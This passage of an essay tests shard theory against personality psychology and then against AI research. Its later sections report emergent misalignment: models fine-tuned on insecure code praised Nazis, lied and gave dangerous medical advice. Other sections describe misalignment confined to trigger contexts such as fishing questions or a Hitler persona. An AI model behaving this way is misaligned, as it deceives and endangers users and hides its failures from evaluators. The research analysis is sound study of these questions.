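The reader who described the lamprey thought that the resemblance made shard theory more likely to be true. When two groups reach the same idea separately, that is some evidence for it, but the evidence is weaker if they started from similar material. CAPS and shard theory both started from learning from reward, neural networks and the everyday observation that people act differently in different places. The two theories are also most alike in their most general claims, which are compatible with many other theories of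 the mind. Their agreement therefore gives little support to anything specific to shard theory, such as the idea that genes cannot specify a fear of death.

The critic's complaint about terminology applies well to personality psychology. If-then signatures are the nearest thing in psychology to what shard theory predicts for individual people, but someone who searches for research on "shards" will not find the summer camp study of these signatures.

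Shard theory could complement CAPS as a hypothesis about how Leo or Jonas acquired the network that Mischel and Shoda describe. Turner accepted a similar role for it in relation to an idea from economics, that people construct their preferences when they have to make a choice instead of consulting a fixed list. Another reader thought shard theory might be a new version of this idea. Turner agreed that the two had much in common, but said he wanted to predict which circuits a brain would learn, given its starting state and its reward system. He granted that shard theory could be seen as a hypothesis about where such preferences come from.

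## What does the evidence on people imply for shard theory?

Psychologists can't directly check shard theory's explanation of how people like Leo and Jonas behave, because they have no record of what rewarded those people as they grew up. But they know a good deal about what any theory of human values has to explain, such as why people who resist one temptation to be dishonest are slightly more likely to resist very different ones, and why twins resemble each other in their politics.

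### Can shards give people stable averages?

Shard theory is compatible with stable averages in behavior. Mischel and Shoda's simulated people behaved consistently on average even though the model had no unit for friendliness, and the same reasoning applies to shards. Someone whose learned circuits stay the same, and who meets much the same mix of situations every month, will behave much the same on average every month. Epstein's and Fleeson's findings about averages therefore don't count against the theory. Neither does Funder and Ozer's argument that a correlation of .40 is not small, because it concerns how useful traits are for prediction, not where they come from.

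Correlations between situations are harder to explain. They averaged about .23 in Hartshorne and May's honesty tests and .13 at Carleton College. Both figures are low, as one would expect if values depend on context, but they are above zero. For example, if children's rewards around tests were unrelated to their rewards around money, the correlation between copying and stealing should be about zero.

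Shard theory does include something that would raise the correlation. A shard is also active, though less so, in contexts that resemble those in which reward strengthened it. Let *T* be how strongly a child's past rewards favour cheating on tests, and *M* how strongly they favour taking money. Suppose that *T* and *M* are unrelated across children and both have a variance of 1, and that a fraction *w* of each spills over into the other situation:

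cheating on tests = *T* + *wM*

taking money = *M* + *wT*

The covariance between the two behaviours is 2*w* and the variance of each is 1 + *w*², so the correlation is

*r* = 2*w* / (1 + *w*²)

If the spillover, *w*, is .10, the correlation, *r*, is .20. If chance accounts for half of the variance in what children do, *w* has to be about .20 to produce the same correlation. In both cases, a small spillover is enough to produce correlations like those reported in 1928.

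But a correlation of .20 would also appear without any spillover if the two histories correlated at .20, perhaps because parents who punish copying also tend to punish theft. It would also appear if some children were naturally more afraid of getting caught. We can't tell from the size of the correlation which explanation is right. The higher correlations that Hartshorne and May found between tests with similar motives or settings are more informative, since spillover should be greatest there. A single trait that affected every test equally would not produce that pattern, although a trait combined with some narrower habits would.

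Pope and Turner allow shards to differ in breadth. One might be active only when a hungry person sees a lollipop, while the honesty shard of someone who tells the truth everywhere could be as broad as a trait. If Hartshorne and May had found a correlation of .80 between copying and stealing, Mischel would have been wrong, but a shard theorist could have said that most children have a broad honesty shard. The low correlations are therefore better seen as an estimate of how far a learned value usually spreads, which shard theory leaves open, than as a successful prediction of the theory. Honesty and conscientiousness seem not to spread very far.

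### Why do the same broad dimensions appear in most people?

Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by looking at which descriptions go together. Talkative people also tend to be cheerful and assertive, so psychologists group these qualities under extraversion. This is surprising if values grow out of each person's own history, because one person might be rewarded for talking but not for taking charge, and another the reverse. If such histories were unrelated across a large population, they would leave no broad dimensions.

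The most promising explanation is that one inborn setting affects many shards. Take the rewarding smiles in CHAI's example of friendship. Suppose that Ida and Max have each earned thirty smiles by joking and twenty by joining a group, but that a smile has twice as much effect on Ida. If the strength of a shard is simply

strength = effect of one reward × number of rewards

and one smile counts as 2 for Ida and 1 for Max, then Ida scores 60 for joking and 40 for joining in, while Max scores 30 and 20. In a school full of such children, those who joked more would also tend to join in more, and a psychologist would find a dimension much like extraversion. Read and Miller's network, in which people differ in how sensitive they are to good and bad prospects, works in a similar way.

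However, Pope and Turner don't specify how many such settings people have or which rewards each one affects. Their theory therefore gives no reason to expect five dimensions instead of two or ten. A shard theorist could borrow a list of settings from trait research, but then the theory would fit the Big Five only because the theorist had adjusted it. Accepting this explanation also means conceding a good deal to trait psychologists, because Ida's sensitivity to smiles is a lasting characteristic that distinguishes her from other people and shows in many situations.

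Another possibility is that rewards come in bundles. Schools praise children for being punctual, working neatly and finishing their homework, so a child who responds well to school may learn all of these together. If so, the dimensions should look different in societies that reward different things. Michael Gurven and colleagues found some evidence of this when they gave a Big Five questionnaire to 632 Tsimane adults, who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon. The usual five dimensions did not appear, and the answers fell more naturally into two, roughly how sociable and helpful people were and how hard they worked. But a translated questionnaire may work badly among people who rarely fill one in. If rewards come in bundles, the behaviours a college rewards should also be strongly linked, but at Carleton those links were weak.

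Raters may also imagine some of the structure, as Newcomb's counsellors imagined much of the boys' consistency. This can't be the whole explanation, because Big Five scores predict what people report doing from hour to hour and, more weakly, whether they divorce.

Values have a common structure as well. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people to rate the importance of 56 values, such as freedom, wealth and social order, and grouped them into ten types arranged in a circle. People who care about one type, such as tradition, tend to care about its neighbours, such as conformity. Opposite types, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to be unrelated or to compete. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues report in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* that studies of more than 200 samples from over 70 countries support this arrangement.

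A shard theorist can explain the circle without assuming ten inborn values. In every country, an evening spent on one's career can't be spent helping a friend, so people everywhere may learn that these aims conflict. But a psychologist who believes that evolution gave everyone the same basic motives would expect much the same circle.

### What do twin studies show?

If Ida was born more sensitive to smiles than Max, genes may be part of the reason. The usual way to find out is to compare twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genetic differences found between people. If *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait, and *r*ₓ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimate is

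heritability = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ₓ)

A correlation of .45 for identical twins and .25 for fraternal twins would give a heritability of .40. The estimated effect of growing up in the same home is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, or .05. The remaining .55 covers everything that makes identical twins in the same home differ, including measurement error.

Heritability describes the differences between people in a particular population, so a figure of .40 does not mean that 40 per cent of someone's honesty comes from her genes. The figure may change if people's circumstances become more or less alike.

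In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used research on heritability to criticise shard theory. He cited a review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of .49. He put the heritability of both the Big Five and political values at about .40. He also listed studies that found genetic influences on religious belief, food preferences, moral intuitions and attitudes towards dishonesty. For most traits, growing up in the same home made little difference.

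Miller called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account of human values, because it allows for a few crude inborn rewards and leaves nearly everything else to learning. He thought the twin studies contradicted Pope and Turner's assumption that the brain's fine wiring starts out mostly random.

### Can genes influence a value without specifying it?

Political values are a good test case because it is hard to see how genes could specify them. A reader of Pope and Turner's essay pointed out that political attitudes are heritable, even though nobody is born with a concept of Democrats or Republicans.

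Turner compared this with mathematics. Mathematical ability is heritable too, but he thought it unlikely that genes specify any mathematics, which our distant ancestors hardly needed. Genes might instead affect how well a brain region learns, or how its neurons tend to connect before learning begins. Similarly, AI engineers can draw a neural network's random starting weights from a wide or a narrow range, which can affect how well the network learns without putting any knowledge into it.

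Pope's reply to Miller was similar. He expected genes to explain about half of the differences between people in most traits, including values, and saw shard theory as a claim about how genes do this. People might, for example, inherit different reward systems. He pointed to breeders who domesticated foxes by selection, which he thought could work only if the foxes already differed genetically in what they found rewarding.

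In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, Pope gave the simpler example of a person who finds sugar unusually rewarding and so grows up liking sweets. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how the same explanation could apply to how often people pray. Pope admitted this was one of the harder cases. He suggested that genes might build a circuit that roughly detects awe, and that people who find awe more rewarding might be more drawn to religion.

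Filan objected that if each brain learns its emotions for itself, awe might end up in a different place in every brain, so no inborn circuit could detect it. Pope replied that the circuit could respond to a pattern of activity instead of a place. It might also combine cruder signals. For example, a state that often accompanies both hunger and pain is more likely than most to be anger. Genes could therefore influence an abstract value indirectly, but Pope had no evidence that they influence religion this way.

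He used a similar idea to explain the rats that sought out salt when they were short of it. In his account, genes build a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt, and this circuit becomes linked to what the rat learns about where salt is. When the rat runs short of salt, the genes can then make those places attractive without any new reward. This is plausible, but it gives the rat an inborn want and leaves learning to fill in the details. The more wants of this kind a shard theorist adds, the less the theory differs from Miller's own view.

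Miller also argued that if genes influenced people mainly by setting up a reward system before birth, their influence should fade as people gained experience. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Pope answered that a person's reward system operates throughout life. An AI agent that learns from reward behaves randomly at first, and its behaviour reflects the reward more as training continues. The effects of inborn differences in reward could likewise build up over the years. Pope's argument is stronger, and intelligence may not be typical anyway, since one of the reviews that Miller cites found that the heritability of personality traits falls slightly with age.

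They also disagreed about how much a genome can specify. Pope pointed out that the human genome has only about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's trillions of connections one by one. But as a reader objected, a short set of instructions can produce a large and orderly structure, and spiders spin webs without being taught. Sergey Shuvaev, Anthony Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks. They compressed the connections of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt networks sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any further learning. The genome's small size therefore doesn't rule out elaborate inborn behaviour.

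### Siblings who grow up together

The small effect of a shared home may be a bigger problem for shard theory than heritability is. Pope and Turner's examples often involve parents and teachers who reward children for obeying or helping. If families differ in what they reward, and these rewards shape lasting values, growing up together should make children more alike than their genes alone would, but on most traits it has little effect.

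A shard theorist could answer that parents reward siblings for different things, or that friends matter more than parents. Such influences could account for some of the .55 left over in the example above. But the .55 also includes the effects of misread questions, infections in infancy and accidents of brain development, and nobody knows how much of it comes from reward.

The effects of genes and rewards are also hard to separate. A cheerful baby probably receives more smiles than an irritable one, so her temperament gives her a different history of reward. If she grows up to be friendly as a result, a twin study will attribute the whole effect to her genes. A shard theorist can't simply attribute people's averages to genes and their if-then patterns to reward, because Borkenau and colleagues found that genes also influenced the shape of twins' profiles.

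Heritability therefore doesn't measure how much reward matters, and a heritability of .40 for political values neither refutes nor supports shard theory. Pope said that the theory does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism, which hardly anyone defends.

### When do people act on their values?

Psychologists who study values directly usually use the word to mean ideals that people consider important, such as equality or protecting nature. The word has a broader meaning in shard theory, but these ideals matter most for knowing whether people act on their principles.

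In *Motivated decision-making* (2002), Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland reported six studies of when people act on their values. In part of this research, they primed participants by bringing environmental values to mind before a seemingly unrelated choice, such as which television to buy. Participants then paid more attention to environmental information, gave it more weight and chose greener products, but only if environmental values were central to how they saw themselves.

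People also made choices in line with a value after acting against it in an unrelated context. In another study, people whose altruistic values were central gave money in line with those values when the researchers had made them more self-aware. Verplanken and Holland concluded that values guided behaviour "only if values were cognitively activated and central to the self".

If values are contextual influences on decisions, activation should matter, and it did. People for whom the environment was central made greener choices when something had reminded them of it than when nothing had. Shard theory has a harder time explaining why the self matters. A shard theorist could say that people who don't see the environment as central have only a weak environmental shard, so a reminder has little to activate. But centrality is about how a person sees herself, and the basic theory leaves out that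 kind of top-down influence.

A trait psychologist could explain the same result. Perhaps people have a lasting level of concern for the environment, and a reminder leads those with high concern to apply it. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how the participants came to care about the environment, which studies of activation don't address.

How people are thinking about themselves also affects how they organise values in memory. *Different selves, different values* (Verplanken, Trafimow and colleagues, 2009) reports three experiments. In the first, focusing on the self while taking in a set of values led people to group individualistic values separately from those concerned with relationships. This supports Pope and Turner's view that the relevant context is partly mental. Someone may have different values in mind when thinking of themselves as a colleague than as a friend,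 even if their surroundings stay the same.

Maio and colleagues found that activating one value can also weaken others. People primed with achievement values did better at a puzzle but gave the experimenter less help, and priming with benevolence values had the opposite effects. In two other experiments, priming with security values made people cleaner and less curious, while priming with values such as independence made them less clean and more curious.

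Their first experiment changed how important people considered certain values. Compatible values also became more important, opposing ones became less important, and unrelated ones stayed the same. Pope and Turner's idea of bidding could explain the results for behaviour, if a wish to succeed and a wish to help were competing for the same effort. Bidding explains the changed ratings less well, because the participants weren't choosing between plans. Those ratings suggest that values excite and inhibit one another directly, as the units in CAPS do.

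All these priming results call for some caution, because other researchers have since failed to replicate several well-known experiments in which a few words seemed to change people's behaviour.

### Values at home, at school and eight years later

A more natural way to study context is to ask the same people about their values in different parts of their lives. Ella Daniel and colleagues had about 3,500 adolescents in Israel and Germany rate their values in relation to their family, their school and their country. The ratings differed more between these contexts for older adolescents than for younger ones, and more for immigrants than for other adolescents.

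Shard theory offers a natural explanation for the second finding, since an immigrant's parents and teachers are more likely to reward different things. But the adolescents may have been reporting what they thought each setting expected of them. Someone could rate obedience as more important at home than at school because they know their parents expect more of it than their teachers do, even if they don't value it themselves.

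Ewa Skimina and colleagues used experience sampling to study values, contacting several hundred people seven times a day for a week to ask what they were doing and which values it expressed. These momentary value states formed roughly the same circle as Schwartz's questionnaire ratings, though people's general values only modestly predicted what they were doing at a given moment. Fleeson found much the same for traits.

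People's general values are also fairly stable over the years. An Italian study followed young adults from age 20 to 28, and those who cared more than others about a value at the start usually still did at the end. Shard theory can explain this if the participants' learned circuits persisted and they kept receiving similar rewards. In that case, people's values should change most when their lives change most.

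Anat Bardi and colleagues found some support for this in a study of three groups: new police recruits, students of business or psychology, and Poles who had moved to Britain. Values adapted most clearly among the migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways. But in all three groups, people's values already suited their new surroundings soon after they arrived, so many had probably chosen them because of their values.

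This makes life histories hard to use as evidence. An experienced police officer who values order may have come to value it because her colleagues rewarded it with approval for years, or she may have joined the police because she already valued order. In the second case, her values led to the rewards, but a complete record of her career would make it look as though the rewards had led to her values.

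### Did the authors name a result that would prove them wrong?

Pope and Turner support their theory mainly by explaining things that people already knew, such as the greater willingness to help a child one can see. How much such an explanation is worth depends on how well other theories explain the same thing. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × P(result | shard theory) / P(result | rival theory)

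where P is how probable each theory makes the result. If both theories make it 95 per cent likely that people will help the nearby child more readily, the ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's mind. Now suppose that shard theory is equally compatible with ten possible results, while a rival theory predicts the one that occurs. The ratio is 1 to 10. The result is then evidence against shard theory, even though a shard theorist can explain it.

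When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, the authors replied that the theory was "best falsified via its assumptions". It would be in doubt if the brain did not learn by reinforcement, or if evolution had built most of the mind out of specialised modules. They expected direct experiments to be difficult, because a person's shards depend on the details of past rewards and on what the person believed at the time. They accepted that the theory doesn't rule out large ranges of values, since someone with the right history could develop almost any arrangement of them. They thought this was right because people's values vary widely.

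Testing shard theory's assumptions isn't enough to test the theory. Most neuroscientists already accept that the brain learns from reward, but even if it does, people's adult values could still depend mainly on temperament, imitation or moral reflection.

The authors also acknowledged results they could not explain. An experiment with pigeons seemed to contradict their shard-theory account of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because one has already invested in it. They allowed that they might have misapplied the theory. When asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, they could only guess that people might learn it from their culture or from bad experiences of being left alone.

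### How could one separate reward from temperament?

One reader predicted that people who grew up with reliable adults would be more willing to wait for a larger reward. Celeste Kidd and colleagues tested a small version of this idea in 2013. An adult promised 28 children better art materials and kept the promise to only half of them. Each child could then eat one marshmallow straight away or wait for two. Children who had received the materials waited about twelve minutes on average, while the others waited about three.

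This shows that a very short history can have a large effect. But the disappointed children may have stopped believing the adult while still wanting the second marshmallow as much as ever. Mischel would call this loss of trust a change in expectancy, and Pope and Turner would place it in the child's world model.

A better test would give children different histories of reward at random and then look for different if-then patterns. Suppose that researchers recruit pairs of identical six-year-old twins. For several months, an adult responds warmly whenever one twin helps another child in the craft room, and whenever the other twin does so in the garden. A coin toss decides which twin belongs to which place, and both receive the same amount of warmth. Observers who don't know the result of the toss then record how often each twin helps in both places when no adult responds. The effect of the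 histories in one pair is

*D* = (craft − garden for the craft-room twin) − (craft − garden for the garden twin)

If the first twin helps on 60 per cent of occasions in the craft room and 40 per cent in the garden, and the second on 45 and 55 per cent, *D* is 20 − (−10), or 30 percentage points. Temperament the twins share through their genes cancels out, as does anything about the craft room that makes all children more helpful there. If reward had no lasting effect on where children help, *D* would average zero over many pairs. Temperament could still show in the results, because some pairs would help more than others in both places.

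To test shard theory's claim about similar contexts, the researchers would also have to ask children how similar other places seemed to the original one, and then watch the twins in those places. If the claim is right, the twins' histories should have less effect in places that seem less like the one where helping got a warm response. Another group of twins could watch other children receive the warmth without receiving any themselves. If these twins developed the same patterns, imitation would be enough to explain those patterns.

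Before seeing the results, shard theorists would have to say how many months of reward should be enough, since otherwise they could blame a *D* of zero on too short a history. They would also have to say whether they expect the children to come to want to help or only to want the adult's attention. If the children only want attention, telling them that the adult will no longer respond should end the difference between the craft room and the garden.

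Even a large *D* would show only that reward can create an if-then pattern, not that it created most of the patterns people already have. To show that, researchers would have to control for years what children find rewarding, and neither parents nor ethics committees would allow it.

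## Do trained AI systems show if-then patterns or broad traits?

AI developers, unlike parents, decide exactly what earns a reward in training, and they can put a network in the same situation many times. If past reward ties values to contexts, trained networks should be a good place to see it. Alex Turner and his colleagues began with a small network that steers a mouse through mazes on a screen.

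### The mouse and the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated mazes. It earned a reward each time the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore earned about the same reward. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

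*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study that Turner supervised, tests how well distances in a maze predict whether the mouse will go to the cheese or the corner. The study used about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time, which is about 38 per cent fewer errors. The distances were from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

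Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's behavior even after accounting for the number of steps. If the network were a planner whose only goal was to reach the cheese, its behavior would depend only on the steps. Its tendency to go to the cheese seems to depend partly on how near the cheese looks, much as a child drowning in front of us moves us more than one far away.

This fits shard theory quite well. Two things that had always gone with reward came to influence the network separately, and the situation affects which one it follows. But the results were mostly similar in over a dozen networks that Langosco's team had trained with smaller or larger cheese regions. By the standards of the summer camp study, that makes the pattern part of the camp average rather than the signature of one network.

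The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer contains 128 grids of numbers called channels, eleven of which tracked where the cheese was. When they replaced those eleven grids with the ones from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

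Mini and colleagues also measured the difference in the layer's activity with and without cheese. When they subtracted this difference while the network was running, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They found the reverse with a similar measure for the corner, where adding strengthened the pull but subtracting did not weaken it. So neither edit could both strengthen and weaken the pull of its target.

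The edits may not have changed a value. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. In shard theory's terms, that would change the network's world model but not its cheese-seeking value. The behaviour at the forks is therefore better evidence of context-dependent values than the edits are.

### Telling a language model that it is divorced

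Researchers have since given personality tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model carry out longer tasks. They repeated it after telling the model it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just gone through one of six life events, such as divorce or job loss.

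Without such context, the scores hardly varied between runs. After a "divorce", GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points on a scale with a maximum of 60, and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6. The conscientiousness score of the AutoGen framework fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, although AutoGen was running GPT-4o-mini, whose score usually fell by only about 2 when tested on its own.

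These scores are stable when the situation recurs and change when it changes, as Mischel would expect. But the questions included an instruction to consider the model's surroundings, so a model that follows instructions should answer as a divorced person would. Yu and colleagues also conclude that life events change models' scores far more than people's. That comparison is hard to interpret, because in their table Claude Sonnet 4's reaction to divorce is close to the human figure, but they write in the text that two of its traits fell by more than 12 points.

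Instructions about character had a larger effect than the situations did. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 on extraversion when told to be high in it and 20.9 when told to be low. Adding a divorce as the situation lowered the high score by 3.3 points and raised the low one by 0.7. These small changes may only reflect that the scores were near the ends of the scale, where they had little room to move except toward the middle.

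Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, looked at conversation instead of questionnaires. They had GPT-5.2 talk to another model as a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer. In some dialogues they told it to be high in one Big Five trait, and in some they asked for an emotional or a rational style. A different model then rated its personality from what it had written. With no style specified, the variance in the ratings divided as follows:

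| Rated trait | Instruction to be high in the trait | Role | Combination of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| Conscientiousness | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Extraversion | 29% | 25% | 0% |
| Agreeableness | 5% | 8% | 2% |

The first column resembles elevation, and the last resembles shape. An instruction to be extraverted had about the same effect in every role, but the effect of an instruction to be conscientious depended heavily on the role. For neuroticism, the instruction alone accounted for 93 per cent. Style also affected how the model came across, especially how conscientious and agreeable it seemed.

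As with people's truthfulness, these percentages depend on which situations the researchers chose. The salesperson's role was a strong situation, in which the model sounded much the same whatever its instructions, unless they made it neurotic. The ratings also came from a model. A second model's ratings correlated strongly with the first's for neuroticism (*r* = .90) but less strongly for agreeableness (.50), and no human raters checked either set.

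In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for if-then patterns inside two smaller models. They identified "persona neurons", whose activity differs depending on whether the model answers as, for example, an extravert or an introvert. The set of persona neurons varied with the topic of the question. Within a single trait, the most distant topics were about as far apart as different traits. Questions on the same topic produced similar activity, which Wei and colleagues compare to Mischel and Shoda's stable patterns.

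The comparison is weak because questions about one topic share much of their vocabulary and would probably produce similar activity anyway. A better test is whether knowing the topic helps control what the model writes. When Wei and colleagues chose which neurons to adjust based on the topic, the intended trait scored an average of 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for an earlier method that also adjusted neurons. The gain in strength was small, but the trait's strength also varied less between answers.

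Other researchers supply the if-then patterns themselves. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* describes simulated participants with rules such as cooperating less when there is a risk of betrayal. This can make a simulation more realistic, but it can't show that a model has such patterns of its own.

### Do models act as they describe themselves?

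Mischel distrusted questionnaires because they often predicted little except other questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked this for eleven language models. The models answered questions about themselves and did four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (how readily a model goes along with others), honesty (how well its stated confidence held up) and implicit bias.

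Some questions came from a Big Five questionnaire. Others concerned the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. In the first three tasks, the Big Five predicted almost nothing, with correlations of .07 at best. The specific questions did better, at least when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task:

| Task | Self-description and behaviour, same conversation | Self-description and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two kinds of conversation |
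| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The last column shows whether a model behaved similarly with and without the questionnaire earlier in the conversation. Implicit bias hardly changed. Sycophancy changed so much that a model's behaviour in one kind of conversation did not predict its behaviour in the other, so reading its own answers must have altered what the model did. The negative correlations for bias mean that models gave more stereotyped answers under the settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes.

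Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear link between self-description and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not restore the link in any of the other nine. Questionnaires like the one Yu and colleagues used are therefore poor evidence of what a model will do.

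These correlations also differ from the ones in the honesty tests. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 54 combinations of settings, such as how random its answers were, and correlated the results across those settings. They did not test whether models that are more honest than others are also less sycophantic, which is the kind of comparison Hartshorne and May made between children.

### Insecure code and poisonous fish

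The strongest evidence for something like a broad trait comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained only code.

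Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *ClawSafety* (2026) notes that *Nature* has since published the work. The effect did not appear on ordinary questions when the model was trained on examples in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. So the code alone did not cause the effect. One interpretation is that the model learns to act as the kind of assistant who would harm a user, which would affect its answers on any subject.

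According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment appears in models of different families and sizes, and researchers still disagree about why it is so broad. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that its strength varies with the question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards. The fine-tuned models therefore answer worse on average, but they also answer some questions worse than others, in a pattern that comes partly from the original model.

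Dubiński and colleagues showed that the spread can be confined to particular contexts. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and not all of these involved poisonous recipes.

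They found the same with other training data:

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions that resemble the training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

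This resembles discrimination learning, which is how Mischel explains a girl learning to shout in the playground but not at home. Harmless examples about other subjects teach the model to behave well elsewhere, and a training set made up only of harmful examples lacks them. How broad a learned tendency becomes may depend more on what else was in the training data than on whether AI systems "have traits".

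Shard theory is consistent with both results, but it did not predict how far the effects of training on code would spread. It is also mainly a theory of learning from reward, whereas in these experiments the models learned to imitate written examples.

Another experiment bears on what makes two contexts similar. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Such an instruction gives the model a harmless reason for its odd answers and is meant to stop them from spreading to other contexts. When later tested without the instruction, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With it, they nearly always did, and they often did even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Mischel thought that two situations are alike if they mean the same thing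 to the person, but these models seem to have responded to similar wording even when the meaning was the opposite.

The models in that experiment had the same training data and differed only in the random seed, which sets chance details of the training. When told to be funny while role-playing, some never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. Knowing what a network was trained on is therefore not always enough to predict its if-then pattern.

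### Safe in conversation, unsafe with tools?

Developers do much of their safety training on conversations, but they increasingly use models as agents that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training based on human ratings failed to prevent emergent misalignment when the model moved from chat to agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues describe the same work as a case of misalignment that depends on context. Unlike the recipe experiments, MacDiarmid's work involved the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its own models, which makes it more relevant to shard theory.

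*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap between settings. Models fine-tuned on several kinds of data got worse by about the same amount on standard tests of hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. The standard tests would therefore have been a poor guide to how the models ranked as agents.

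However, unsafe behaviour in a new task can also come from a lack of skill, rather than from a value tied to the old task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares networks trained to imitate a safe teacher with networks trained to imitate a teacher who ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the safe teacher's behaviour was much harder to extend to new tasks. The proposed explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. In Mischel's terms, this would be a missing competency, as when a new employee wants to be careful but breaks a safety rule because he has never worked in that laboratory.

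Safety training can also last. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents to be safe, then trained them further to be helpful, and scored them on 144 tasks with simulated tools. The agents kept 84 per cent of their safety gains. Because both rounds of training concerned agents, the result is evidence that safety gains can survive further training, but not that lessons from chat carry over to work with tools.

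### How would one run the honesty tests on models?

None of these studies is a full person-situation analysis, which would test the same set of models in many kinds of situation, several times in each. One could then write each model's behaviour on a given occasion as

behaviour = average for that situation + model's elevation + model's pattern in that situation + chance

Let *E*, *P* and *C* be the variances of the last three terms. If the researchers average over *n* runs in each situation, the two correlations that psychologists argued about are

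consistency across situations = *E* / (*E* + *P* + *C*/*n*)

stability in one situation = (*E* + *P*) / (*E* + *P* + *C*/*n*)

If the shares are the same as in the earlier example of cheating pupils (20, 40 and 40 per cent), going from one run to 100 raises the first correlation from .20 to .33 and the second from .60 to .99. Almost no chance variation remains after 100 runs, so the gap between the two correlations is due to the models' patterns. A computer can test a language model a hundred times in each of fifty situations in an afternoon, whereas no psychologist could observe a child that often.

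Suppose researchers collect 100 answers from a model in each of fifty test situations, and only one situation resembles the model's insecure training data. If the model misbehaves in 22.3 per cent of its answers there and never elsewhere, they should find about 22 bad answers in 5,000. They should also find about 22 from a second model that misbehaves at a steady 0.45 per cent in every situation. The two models have the same elevation but different shapes, because the first model's bad answers all come from one situation while the second's are scattered over the fifty. The shape matters because the first model will look perfectly safe if the researchers leave out that one situation.

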